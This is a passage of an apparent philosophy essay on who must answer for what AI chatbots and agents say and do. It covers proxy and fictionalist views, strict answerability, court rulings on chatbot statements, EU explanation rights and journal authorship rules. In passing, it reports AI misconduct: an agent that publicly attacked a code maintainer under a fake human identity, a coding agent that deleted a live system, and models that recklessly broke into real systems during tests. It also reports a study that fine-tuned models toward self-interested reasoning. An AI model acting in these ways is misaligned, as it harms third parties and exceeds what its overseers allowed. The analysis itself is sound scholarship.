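Leibo and colleagues propose that such an agent would have to register under a lasting identity before it could do business. It might also need capital or insurance to cover damage. Courts could seize the capital or revoke the registration. They compare this arrangement to the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner let a slave trade with and that capped the owner's liability. They also cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that AI systems with property rights would have something to lose, so the threat of a penalty could deter them.

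An agent could escape a penalty by copying itself and starting again under a new name, much as some company directors start new companies to escape debts. Registrars would have to trace each copy to its predecessor or put new agents on probation.

The housing association could try a small version of this by setting aside £5,000 to compensate tenants whom its assistant treats inconsistently. The first tenant would be better off, but the money would be the association's, and losing it might not affect the assistant. Similarly, arresting a ship pays the creditors and worries the owners but doesn't change the ship. The threat of losing money could deter an agent that planned ahead to keep its own account in credit.

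Deterring the agent would not make it answerable to the tenant. If it withholds the name only to avoid a £5,000 fine, its appeal to the complainant's privacy is insincere, and the tenant's point about the public meeting won't change its decision unless the meeting affects the fine. A stake could even make its answers worse. An agent that would forfeit its bond by admitting a mistake has a reason to deny it. Motor insurers similarly advise drivers not to admit fault at the scene of an accident.

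Legal personhood does not guarantee answerability either. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. The river has rights, but anyone who wants reasons for a decision about it has to ask its guardians.

As pragmatists, Leibo and colleagues would ask whether the difference between a deterred agent and an answerable one matters in practice. It would matter to the tenant when nobody was likely to find out what the agent had done, when breaking the rule was worth more than the bond, or when she was right but had no power to impose a penalty. Registration could still help her in a way that the bond could not. If the assistant had one lasting identity, with a record of its reasons attached, she could return the next day and put her objection to the same agent. She would still need the agent to respond to the objection, which money in its account could not guarantee.

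## Whether developers and deployers can answer in the model's place

If a housing association's assistant doesn't help a tenant, she can write to the association, which has a complaints procedure and staff who can read her letter. Many philosophers think she was dealing with the association all along, because they see the model as a proxy speaker, whose statements and promises belong to whoever speaks through it.

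In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr quotes several versions of the proxy view before arguing against it. Philip Nickel wrote in 2013 that it is "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for a promise or assertion, so ultimate responsibility lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel wrote in 2022 that systems that generate language perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them.

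### A form or a spokesperson

When a housing association sends a tenant a printed letter about her rent, the letter is a statement from her landlord, even if nobody wrote it with her in mind, because someone at the association approved the template and can defend it. The association also takes responsibility for what its press officer says, even though she chooses her own words, because it gave her the job and told her what she may speak about.

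Like the press officer, the assistant produces sentences that nobody approved beforehand. But the association can trust a press officer because she understands what she is committing it to and can explain herself afterwards, and philosophers dispute whether a language model can do either. The proxy view can still hold if committing an organisation doesn't require understanding. If the association lets a temp answer the phones on his first morning, callers may reasonably take his answers about rent as the association's, even if he is reading out figures he doesn't understand. The association likewise invites tenants to ask its assistant about complaints, so they may reasonably take the assistant's replies as the association's.

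But Green and Michel's wording seems to pick out the wrong principal. The developer's engineers designed the model, but they know nothing about the noise complaint and have no dealings with the tenant. Someone who designs a printing press does not thereby write the leaflets printed on it. The association is a better candidate, because it put the assistant on its website to do the association's business.

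### Alexa and the cold dinner

Löhr accepts the proxy view for some exchanges. He imagines a future Alexa 2.0 that runs your household devices, keeps you company and gradually learns what you like. If you order chocolate through it and get socks, Amazon owes you the apology. But suppose the assistant wrongly tells you that the sun is shining, doesn't turn the oven on when you asked it to, or promises to buy you a new product and then doesn't. The manual said it would need about a year to learn, and Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong with it. Löhr thinks you can't reasonably hold Amazon responsible for these failures unless they continue after the assistant should have learned, because Amazon would then have sold you a defective product.

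Löhr adds that duties created by speech are owed to particular people. If I promise to mow your lawn, you can complain when I don't, but a passer-by can't. The whole community, however, may hold a negligent driver to account. So even if Amazon accepted general responsibility for its product, it would remain unclear who owed *you* the truth about the weather. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He thinks we must either deny that chatbots make statements or promises, which leaves us with no words for what they do, or broaden our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers to broaden it.

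The point about particular hearers doesn't count against companies, since a shop that promises to deliver your sofa on Tuesday owes the delivery to you, not to your neighbours. Löhr's case therefore depends on his premise that Amazon isn't answerable for an ordinary false statement by a working product.

That is plausible for some products. A company that sells a kitchen thermometer accurate to within one degree hasn't told you the temperature of your soup. But nobody concludes that the thermometer is responsible for the reading instead. If Alexa's remark about the sun is like that reading, Löhr has shown that it isn't Amazon's statement, but he still has to show that it is anyone's statement.

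The premise is much weaker in the tenant's case. Alexa's owner bought the device, agreed to train it and knew that it would make mistakes. The tenant did none of this, and she was asking her landlord about a matter between the two of them. If a new officer told her the wrong rent, his inexperience might excuse him, but the association would still owe her the right figure. A newspaper that checked its listings carefully but still printed the wrong time for a film owes its readers a correction. Löhr infers too quickly that Amazon has nothing to answer for from the fact that it is not at fault.

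### Treating the words as make-believe

Löhr also underestimates how loosely people talk about objects. They say that the satnav told them to turn left, but they don't think it made a commitment. Fintan Mallory's fictionalism, which Löhr mentions in passing, is a more developed way out of the dilemma. It treats a chatbot's speech acts as make-believe. Users could then still say that Alexa "promised", as readers say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, and nobody would have to find a real person who made the promise.

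This explains how people talk better than it explains what anyone owes them. At a historic house, a guide dressed as a Tudor cook may tell you that the queen will dine at six and that the café closes at five. The remark about the queen is part of the pretence, but if you miss the café because he got the time wrong, you can complain to the house. The tenant's question was like one about the café. Even if the assistant is only a character, the association chose to have that character inform people about real complaints.

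### The lift on the 34th floor

Löhr's gap is a variation on one that Andreas Matthias described in 2004. Löhr quotes Matthias's example of a lift that learns from traffic in an office building how to shorten waiting times. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves expensive. Matthias argued that the manufacturer can't justly be held responsible for this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use and the manufacturer could neither predict nor control what it did. The manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. But people normally count as responsible only for what they could foresee and control, so nobody seems to be responsible for the wait itself.

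Critics reply that some of these cases are just accidents, for which we shouldn't expect to find a responsible person. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) also suggests that, in some settings, it may be better to overcome people's desire to blame someone after a harm than to satisfy it.

Unlike the lift's settings, the housing assistant's weights don't change in use, but neither the developer nor the association could have predicted that it would refuse to tell one tenant what it told another. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that. The tenant who was refused still wants someone to tell her whether the refusal was right and, if so, why the other tenant got an answer, even if she doesn't want to blame anyone.

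### Answering without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a gap. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Kiener thinks the driver must answer to the child's parents, and proposes that someone is morally answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

- He caused the harm or contributed to it.
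- He already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, because it requires no fault. The driver can avoid blame by showing that he took proper care, but he still owes the parents an answer. He may only need to tell them that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident. They are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it.

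Kiener's argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason doesn't disappear when you fail to act on it. If you should have taken your children to the beach today and didn't, you should take them tomorrow or make it up to them another way. The driver can't undo the accident, but he can do the next best thing, which includes facing the parents' questions. Dismissing the death as bad luck would disrespect them. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment the driver made.

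Kiener seems right that the driver owes the parents something, but it isn't a justification of the child's death. He can justify his driving, such as his speed and the state of his brakes. A company is in much the same position if its system does something the company took reasonable care to prevent.

Kiener thinks many people involved with AI are in the position of such a driver. Suppose Carol's software speeds a car up whenever its sensors detect a gap in the fog, and Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused it to. Kiener holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole crash. He takes from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman the point that a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. A small contribution may make someone's duty to answer less pressing,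 but it doesn't remove the duty.

The victims of the crash can't question every engineer, tester, regulator and consultant, and it would be arbitrary to pick out a few. Kiener's solution is for someone to volunteer to answer. He had argued in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022) that people can make themselves answerable for harm by an AI system through a deliberate speech act, much as people give permission by consenting. They can do this before or after the harm. He rejected Champagne and Tonkens's stronger proposal that a military commander must accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do. He limited the power to take on responsibility this way to answerability, and accepted that even there its effect may be small.

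One objection is that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener now replies that the responsibility already existed, and that the person who announces it only gives others permission to hold her to it, so she can't complain of being singled out. Kiener (2025) develops the two ideas together at book length.

The proposal would help the tenant if the association and the developer each referred her to the other. If the association announced that it would answer for anything its assistant tells tenants, she would know where to write, but the association would still need to have something to tell her.

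### What the bank could tell Lucie

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage application because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, explains that its designers trained it on millions of old cases, and lets her watch it process some 100,000 numbers about her. But when she asks whether the problem was her income, her late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter, the bank can't tell her.

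The bank may still be able to justify turning Lucie down. An employee could compare her income with the repayments and find that she couldn't afford them, which would be a good reason to refuse the loan, whatever the network had done. Like the judge who decided before lunch, the bank would then have to reconsider if Lucie showed that it had her income wrong.

Companies may instead answer by describing their aims. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a bank that trains its loan software using only the bank's overall financial health as feedback. The chief executive asks what the software looks for in an application, and the programmer doesn't know. He could reply that it looks for loans that will be good for the bank, but if a human adviser explained his method that way, we would think he was holding something back. Similarly, a developer that tells the tenant it trained the model to be helpful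 and respect privacy hasn't told her what distinguished her request from the other tenant's.

Sometimes the cause does matter to the justification. Suppose the tenant suspects that the assistant refused her because her name sounds foreign. The association can't answer this suspicion by defending its confidentiality rule, because even a good rule can be enforced only against people with foreign names. It also can't recover everything that produced one reply, but it could run her conversation 200 times with her name and 200 times with a different one, and compare how often the assistant refuses. A large difference would be good evidence of discrimination. If there was no difference, the two tenants' answers might have differed at random, and the association would then have to defend leaving such matters to chance.

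### Who could answer which question

Suppose the first tenant complains. A housing officer asks the assistant to summarise the case and writes to her based on the summary, repeating that the man's identity is confidential. The tenant could now question three parties.

| Party | What it could justify | What it would struggle to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model to handle personal information, how it tested for inconsistent answers, and what it told deployers about them | Whether a man who has spoken publicly about his complaint still needs protection |
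| Association | Its confidentiality rule, its instructions to the assistant, and its decision to use one for complaints at all | Why the model didn't follow the rule when the second tenant asked |
| Officer | Her letter, including her decision to trust the summary | The original refusal, in which she had no part |

The officer can't refer the tenant back to the assistant. She made the letter's reason her own by signing it, so if the summary left out the public meeting, she has to explain why she didn't check the conversation. The association also has to answer for her working conditions. If it gives her four minutes for each letter, she may have a good excuse for not checking, while the association may have no good excuse for the time limit.

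Even if all three answer as fully as they can, nobody can tell the tenant what happened to her argument when she first made it. An officer who had ignored it could explain why, or admit to not listening. The association can consider the argument now, and may well accept it, but it can't defend an earlier decision if nobody made one. For a tenant who only wants a name, a prompt hearing from an officer may be just as good. A hearing would not help a tenant who had accepted a bad reason and missed the deadline for an appeal.

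### Training and instructions

The questions can be divided this way only if someone can separate the effects of training from those of the association's instructions. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) tested how each affects the reasons a model gives. They took a public collection of rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, drawn partly from Reddit, and had a separate model write a self-interested opposite for each rule. They then fine-tuned (further trained) copies of three small models on either the original rules or the opposites.

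The models faced 100 dilemmas. In half of them, a personal assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. In the others, an administrator's assistant finds that an unqualified candidate was chosen through favouritism. The models received either no special system prompt, one that favoured the norms, or one that favoured breaking them. Two researchers classified a sample of 180 rationales from each model without knowing which version had produced which answer.

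Without a special prompt, the version of LLaMA-3.2-11B trained on the opposites of the norms gave self-interested reasons, such as protecting someone's reputation, 85% of the time. With the prompt favouring the norms, it always appealed to moral principles. The original LLaMA, which had been trained on neither set of rules, gave self-interested reasons 85% of the time when the prompt favoured breaking the norms. The sample contained about 20 rationales for each combination, so 85% means roughly 17. Pixtral-12B shifted in the same direction but was often incoherent. Qwen-3.5-9B changed less, and about 70% of its rationales remained moral after training on the opposites.

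So an association that writes its assistant's system prompt can't send every question about the assistant's reasons to the developer. The results also show that it can be hard to find out who is responsible for a bad reason. Training and prompting each produced the same share of self-interested rationales in LLaMA, so nobody could tell from a single rationale which had caused it. To find out, the tenant would need the association to have kept its old prompts, and whoever fine-tuned the model to have kept a record of the data.

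The experiment has several weaknesses. The models were small, and one model wrote all the opposites. The scenarios that came with the opposites were also more than twice as long as the originals, so some of the effect may be due to style. Nguyen and colleagues are also unclear about which choice was right. They introduce keeping the secret as the safe option, but their examples treat concealment as the failure. The findings about reasons are therefore easier to interpret than those about actions, especially for a landlord that may have good grounds to keep a name confidential.

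One proposal is to treat a model's rationales as testimony that auditors can question, even if the model composed them after the event. The rationales seem more useful as evidence of how the model was trained and instructed than as testimony. They can also mislead the person who receives them. On a separate test of 1,819 items, 63.4% of the answers from the LLaMA trained on the opposites were wrong by the reference rules but internally consistent. A tenant would find such an answer harder to dispute than an inconsistent one.

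### When nobody can be found

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), another team with the same lead researcher, are more pessimistic about holding anyone to account. In *No One to Blame*, they argue that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They analysed 15 papers and re-analysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, which they had collected for a broader project. From these they derived 20 conditions that undermine accountability, and a question to test for each.

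One engineer said in an interview that in ordinary software it is clear when, for example, line 300 of a file caused a problem, whereas with AI it is difficult to identify anyone to blame. A researcher wondered whether a developer was still accountable for a model that had been learning on its own for six months. The interviews also revealed that people who build AI are often unaware of the standards that apply to them, a more mundane condition that was missing from the 15 papers.

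The team then applied the questions to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular programming library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent responded by publishing a personal attack on him. It had a blog and social media accounts under an invented human identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case.

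That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the questions asks whether the AI system is a legal person, and almost any system would fail it. The case also doesn't show that accountability was unachievable. Someone had set the agent running and could have answered for it, but they were hard to find. A rule requiring people to register their agents might have solved this. The researchers accept that new rules or incentives could in principle change most of their conditions. Their claim is more convincing when applied to holding the AI system itself to account, which they think no reform could make possible.

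The tenant already knows who her landlord is, but she could easily be affected by one of the 20 conditions, that the person formally responsible for a system may have no authority over it. If the association appoints an officer to answer for its assistant but doesn't let him read the logs or change the instructions, his reply to her letter probably won't give her an answer. Taking answerability, as Kiener proposes, therefore does little for her unless the officer also has the power to investigate and put things right.

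### No certificate, no assertion

Another approach is to stop machines from making statements that nobody could defend. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes that in high-stakes matters, an AI system should assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that outsiders can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined" and give the reason. The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody could assert a mathematical claim without a construction that proved it.

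In the simplest version, the system scores how strongly the public record supports a claim. It also calculates a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u, between which the exact score must lie. An institution outside the system has set a threshold τ for how much support is enough. The system then follows this rule:

- **Assert** if ℓ ≥ τ.
- **Deny** if u < τ.
- Return **Undetermined** in all other cases.

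In Jülich's example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a minister acted corruptly in leasing out oil reserves, and the threshold is 0.7. With only press reports and leaked documents available, the bounds are 0.42 and 0.81, so the chatbot returns Undetermined. A congressional committee then publishes sworn testimony and internal correspondence, which raise the bounds to 0.76 and 0.84. The chatbot may now tell citizens that the allegation is assertible by the stated standard, and it attaches the certificate.

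Jülich also gives a short proof that the third answer is needed. If a system answered yes or no to every question in its scope, each time with a valid certificate, it would be a procedure for settling them all. Few systems in use have such a procedure, and any system that lacks one but always answers yes or no must give some answers without a valid certificate.

Brandom treats speakers as entitled to their claims by default, but Jülich asks machines to show their entitlement first. This seems reasonable when it is so unclear who would answer a challenge. A certificate could show the tenant which records the privacy claim was based on, and she could reply with the minutes of the public meeting.

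However, the rule for denial needs to change. If the bounds were 0.64 and 0.66, the chatbot would have to return "Denied", although the record gave the allegation considerable support. "Denied" would mean only that the support was below 0.7, but many citizens would think the chatbot had cleared the minister. A separate, lower threshold for denial would prevent this. The bounds also show only that the system has calculated its score accurately, not that the score is a good measure of the evidence. Jülich accepts that a certificate doesn't guarantee truth, and that for large networks the bounds are often too wide to settle anything. The proposal is an ideal that designers can approximate but can't yet build in full.

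For the tenant, "Undetermined" would also have the same effect as a refusal. If the assistant can't establish whether the man's name is still private, it won't give her the name. The association would need staff to take over such cases quickly. Jülich warns that these delays could fall mostly on groups the data represent poorly, and recommends monitoring for this.

A certificate doesn't make the machine answerable either, and Jülich leaves answerability to people. But a certificate could make their job easier, because an officer who has one can see what the assistant relied on and defend or withdraw it when the tenant objects.

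### Whether both could answer

Several people can each be fully responsible for the same thing, as Kiener argues about Carol and Dan. So machines and people could both be responsible for artificial speech, although Nickel's remark suggests that it must be one or the other. If a human officer gives the tenant a bad reason, the tenant can question the officer about the reason and the association about how it trained and supervised the officer. Similarly, if a future assistant met every condition for answerability, the association would still have to defend its decision to let the assistant handle complaints.

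The association would owe the tenant reasons because it is her landlord, whether she had heard from a person, a language model or a recording. Philosophers who want companies to answer for their chatbots therefore don't first have to prove that chatbots can't answer for themselves.

It is reasonable to fear that companies would use an answerable model as a scapegoat. The maintainer whom the OpenClaw agent attacked estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. But employers sometimes shift blame to junior staff too, and the remedy is to insist that the employer also answer, rather than deny that junior staff can give reasons.

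If both the assistant and the association could answer, their answers might conflict. The assistant might concede to the tenant that the man's name is no longer private, while the association maintains that its staff never confirm who has complained. The association can overrule a human officer who makes such a concession, but it then owes the tenant an explanation. It could treat its assistant's concessions the same way, letting tenants rely on them until someone with the authority to do so withdraws them and explains why.

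## How courts, legislatures and scholarly publishers assign the duty to answer

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's attempt to deny responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow bereavement refunds after the flight. Moffatt paid full price and applied afterwards, and Air Canada turned him down. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

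Air Canada's main argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot (quoted in Sookman, 2024). The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and described it as "a remarkable submission". The tribunal said that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

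Companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers at work, so the argument should have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. The tribunal therefore did not need to decide whether a chatbot can answer for anything.

Air Canada also lost because it couldn't justify its own conduct. It pointed out that Moffatt could have found the right information on the other page, but didn't explain why he should have trusted that page more than the chatbot. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman thinks the airline might have had a defence if it had shown that it trained and tested the chatbot carefully. Sookman also mentions a later report that the chatbot's developers hadn't used AI. If so, the ruling belongs with older cases about ordinary programs. In one of these, from 1972, an American court said that "if the computer does not think like a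 man, it is man's fault" and held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

### Chatbots that invent things

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled on a chatbot that did use AI. It belonged to a beauty clinic whose managing directors appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a user asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot said they were. When asked two more questions, it gave them specialist titles that don't exist in German medicine.

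The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers involved no human decision. It added that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the mistake. The judges thought this made no difference, because the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it. The clinic had shown that control after the first complaint by having its technicians add an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from replies. The judges compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, which Germany's highest civil court had already treated as the conduct of the company behind it. They allowed a further appeal.

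The clinic's repair stopped the false claims without explaining them. It may also have made the chatbot less useful. The clinic had advertised some of its other doctors as genuine specialists, and a patient who asked about them would presumably now get a neutral answer too.

According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Canadian and German decisions may indicate that courts are in effect holding companies liable for their chatbots even without fault (strict liability). That reading goes a little further than the rulings. The Canadian tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care, and the judges in Hamm added that the clinic should in any case have foreseen such an obvious question.

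Later that month, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone typed a publisher's name, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes", accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions, and linked it to unrelated companies. None of the cited web pages made that link. Google argued that it was merely passing on other people's information and so had to act only when alerted to an obvious violation. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it assessed the material in new words and only Google could influence the algorithms.

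One of the court's arguments appeals to a responsibility gap. The publisher couldn't sue the cited websites, because they had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for a false claim that took some research to refute. That is a good reason to make somebody answer, and the court chose Google because Google offered the overviews and could check them against their sources. The court made no finding that anyone at Google believed the accusation.

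The judges counted the absence of any such belief against Google. German law strongly protects opinions, and the judges classed some of the accusations as opinions. But they gave Google's freedom of expression little weight, because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody had formed it as a conviction. A company can therefore owe an answer for an opinion that nobody holds. This fits the proxy view better than it fits older law. Wills, who has studied libel in England and Canada, argues that language models undermine common-sense assumptions built into legal doctrine. England's defence of honest opinion may be an example, because it fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion. A restaurant critic might have a defence for a harsh review that a company would lack if its chatbot had written the same words.

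*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) welcomed the Munich ruling. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) described the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. The ruling may not last, because Google has announced an appeal, according to Security Management. Four days after the ruling, a Berlin court reached a different result about AI Overviews. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that a perfume brand had objected to overviews that directed users to cheaper imitations. The Berlin judges held that Google wasn't itself using the brand's trademarks, because the text stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one. The trademark question is narrower than the one in defamation law, so both rulings can be right. Together they suggest that a company has more to answer for when its system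 adds something to its sources.

OpenAI won a defamation case in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host, Mark Walters. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) notes that Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about such errors and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (Loeb & Loeb, 2025) explains that a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. The court held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the accusation that way. *AI one year on* (Tedone, 2026) points out that this was one of three independent grounds for the ruling, as Walters had also failed to show fault or recoverable damage. A claim in Minnesota may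 be a harder test for the industry. Quinn Emanuel describes a company there that wants more than $100 million from Google over an AI answer, which the company says was invented and led customers to cancel contracts.

The tenant is in nearly the opposite position to Riehl. She can't look up the complaint herself, and her landlord has invited her to ask the assistant. An on-screen warning that AI can make mistakes shouldn't excuse the landlord. Prindle Institute (2026) makes this point with the example of a friend who passes on false information and then says that anyone can be wrong. The friend still owes an apology, and he could have kept quiet if the risk worried him. Both German courts added that there would be little point in offering these systems if everyone distrusted their answers.

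### Removing an excuse

California's legislature passed a law, AB 316, that rules out one defence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system that the defendant "developed, modified, or used". DLA Piper explains that under the law, in force since January 2026, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Suppose a landlord's AI assistant tells a tenant that a smell of gas is harmless, and an explosion injures her. The landlord can't defend himself by saying that the assistant reached this view by itself. He can still argue that the smell had nothing to do with the explosion, or that the developer hid a known fault from him.

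The statute prevents the people behind an AI system from using its autonomy as an excuse, but it doesn't declare AI systems incapable of acting autonomously. Many legal systems treat dog bites in much the same way, holding owners responsible without implying that dogs have no minds.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software and AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court can presume the defect. If a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, which answers part of Matthias's worry about machines that change their own settings.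 But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Neither the executive whom the lift left waiting on the 34th floor nor the tenant who was treated inconsistently could claim for the missed meeting or the inconsistent treatment.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that Moffatt succeeded because he had suffered a definite loss with a single cause and had a competent tribunal to go to. They expect that people harmed by several interacting AI systems will rarely be in that position. They also describe a 13-hour outage in December 2025, which Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused by deleting a live system instead of fixing a fault in it. Amazon blamed "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad, though the agent had finished before anyone could intervene. A rule like California's, which stops a company from blaming the machine,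 wouldn't stop it from blaming the engineer.

### A right to be told why

A duty to give reasons is different from liability. Air Canada could have paid Moffatt the day he complained without ever explaining why its chatbot was wrong, and people may be owed an explanation of a decision even when it caused them no harm that a court would compensate.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law entitles people in her position to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the credit agency must explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough,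 but it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the agency claimed that the details were a trade secret, it would have to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

The bank that couldn't tell Lucie which facts had lowered her credit score would probably fail this test. Such an explanation identifies the causes of a decision but doesn't by itself justify it. If the phone customer learned that a different address would have got her the contract, she would know what had counted against her, but could reasonably ask why her address should matter. The same law lets her contest an automated decision and have a person review it. Together, these rights come close to answerability in the strict sense, since she can demand reasons, dispute them and require someone to respond.

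Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a similar right against deployers, even when a member of staff makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain clearly what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

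The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then. When the Munich court considered the Act in May 2026, it found only a right to complain to a supervisory authority.

The tenant would probably fall outside both laws even if she lived in the EU, because a refusal to name a neighbour is unlikely to count as serious enough. The argument about language models depends on the claim that people like her are entitled to reasons from someone. These laws create that entitlement for some decisions, based mainly on how much is at stake for the person affected and not at all on whether the system can give reasons.

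### A company's account of its models' conduct

Companies sometimes explain their conduct publicly before a court requires it. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that the setting was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what it intends for its models. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

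Anthropic's staff can answer for the configuration mistake as any engineers could, by saying who was supposed to check the connection and why nobody did. The models' recklessness is different, because Anthropic diagnosed and criticized their conduct but didn't defend it, and its assessment didn't require it to. If a human security tester had ignored signs that he was inside a stranger's network, the stranger could ask what he had been thinking, and he would answer for himself. Anthropic can only infer from records why the models acted as they did. Medsker and Virmani recommend logs that the software writes at the time, because an AI system may invent its explanation afterwards.

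On the strict view of moral answerability, Anthropic owed the affected organisations an account whether or not it was at fault. Publishing an assessment partly meets that duty. But Anthropic was judging its own models and chose which questions to address. An organisation with a right to an answer could have asked about anything the assessment left out.

### Why journals want authors who can answer

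Scientific publishers have their own rules about who must answer. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, expects every author to meet four conditions:

1. They contributed substantially to the design of the research or to its data.
2. They helped write the paper or revise its content critically.
3. They approved the final version.
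4. They agreed to be accountable for the whole work, and to make sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The fourth condition matters in practice when, for example, a reader discovers that two supposedly different images in a paper are the same and the editor needs someone who can produce the originals. In some fraud cases, co-authors who had accepted credit turned out to know very little about the work.

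In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) advised journals not to list chatbots as authors, because chatbots can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, took the same position. It added that AI tools aren't legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright.

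COPE is right about legal status, but legislators could change it. The claim philosophers dispute is that AI tools can't take responsibility, which the two bodies state without much argument. Their own practice also shows that an author doesn't always have to be able to take responsibility. Journals list authors who died before publication because a surviving colleague can reply for them. A journal could treat a model similarly if a person agreed to answer for the model's part of the work. Readers need someone to answer for each part of a paper, but requiring every contributor to be able to do so is a further choice.

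### Who answers for a proof that a computer has checked

Mathematicians were divided about authorship in 2026. Quanta Magazine reported in November that the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them had signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has listed his computer as a co-author, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, since the 1980s, but readers have always known to send their questions to Zeilberger.

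Readers may still need someone to answer for a proof that a computer has checked. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. But the checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. If the paper announces a result about all prime numbers, but the definition in the code accidentally leaves out the number 2, the proof could be valid at every step without proving the announced theorem. The checker also can't determine which idea makes the proof work, whether that idea would help with a related problem, or whether someone else had it first.

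A human author could answer questions about the proof if she understood it, but she can sign it without understanding it. If a model found the proof and she can't follow it, she is like the housing officer who signed a letter based on a summary. She has to answer for presenting the proof as hers, but may be unable to explain why it proceeds as it does.

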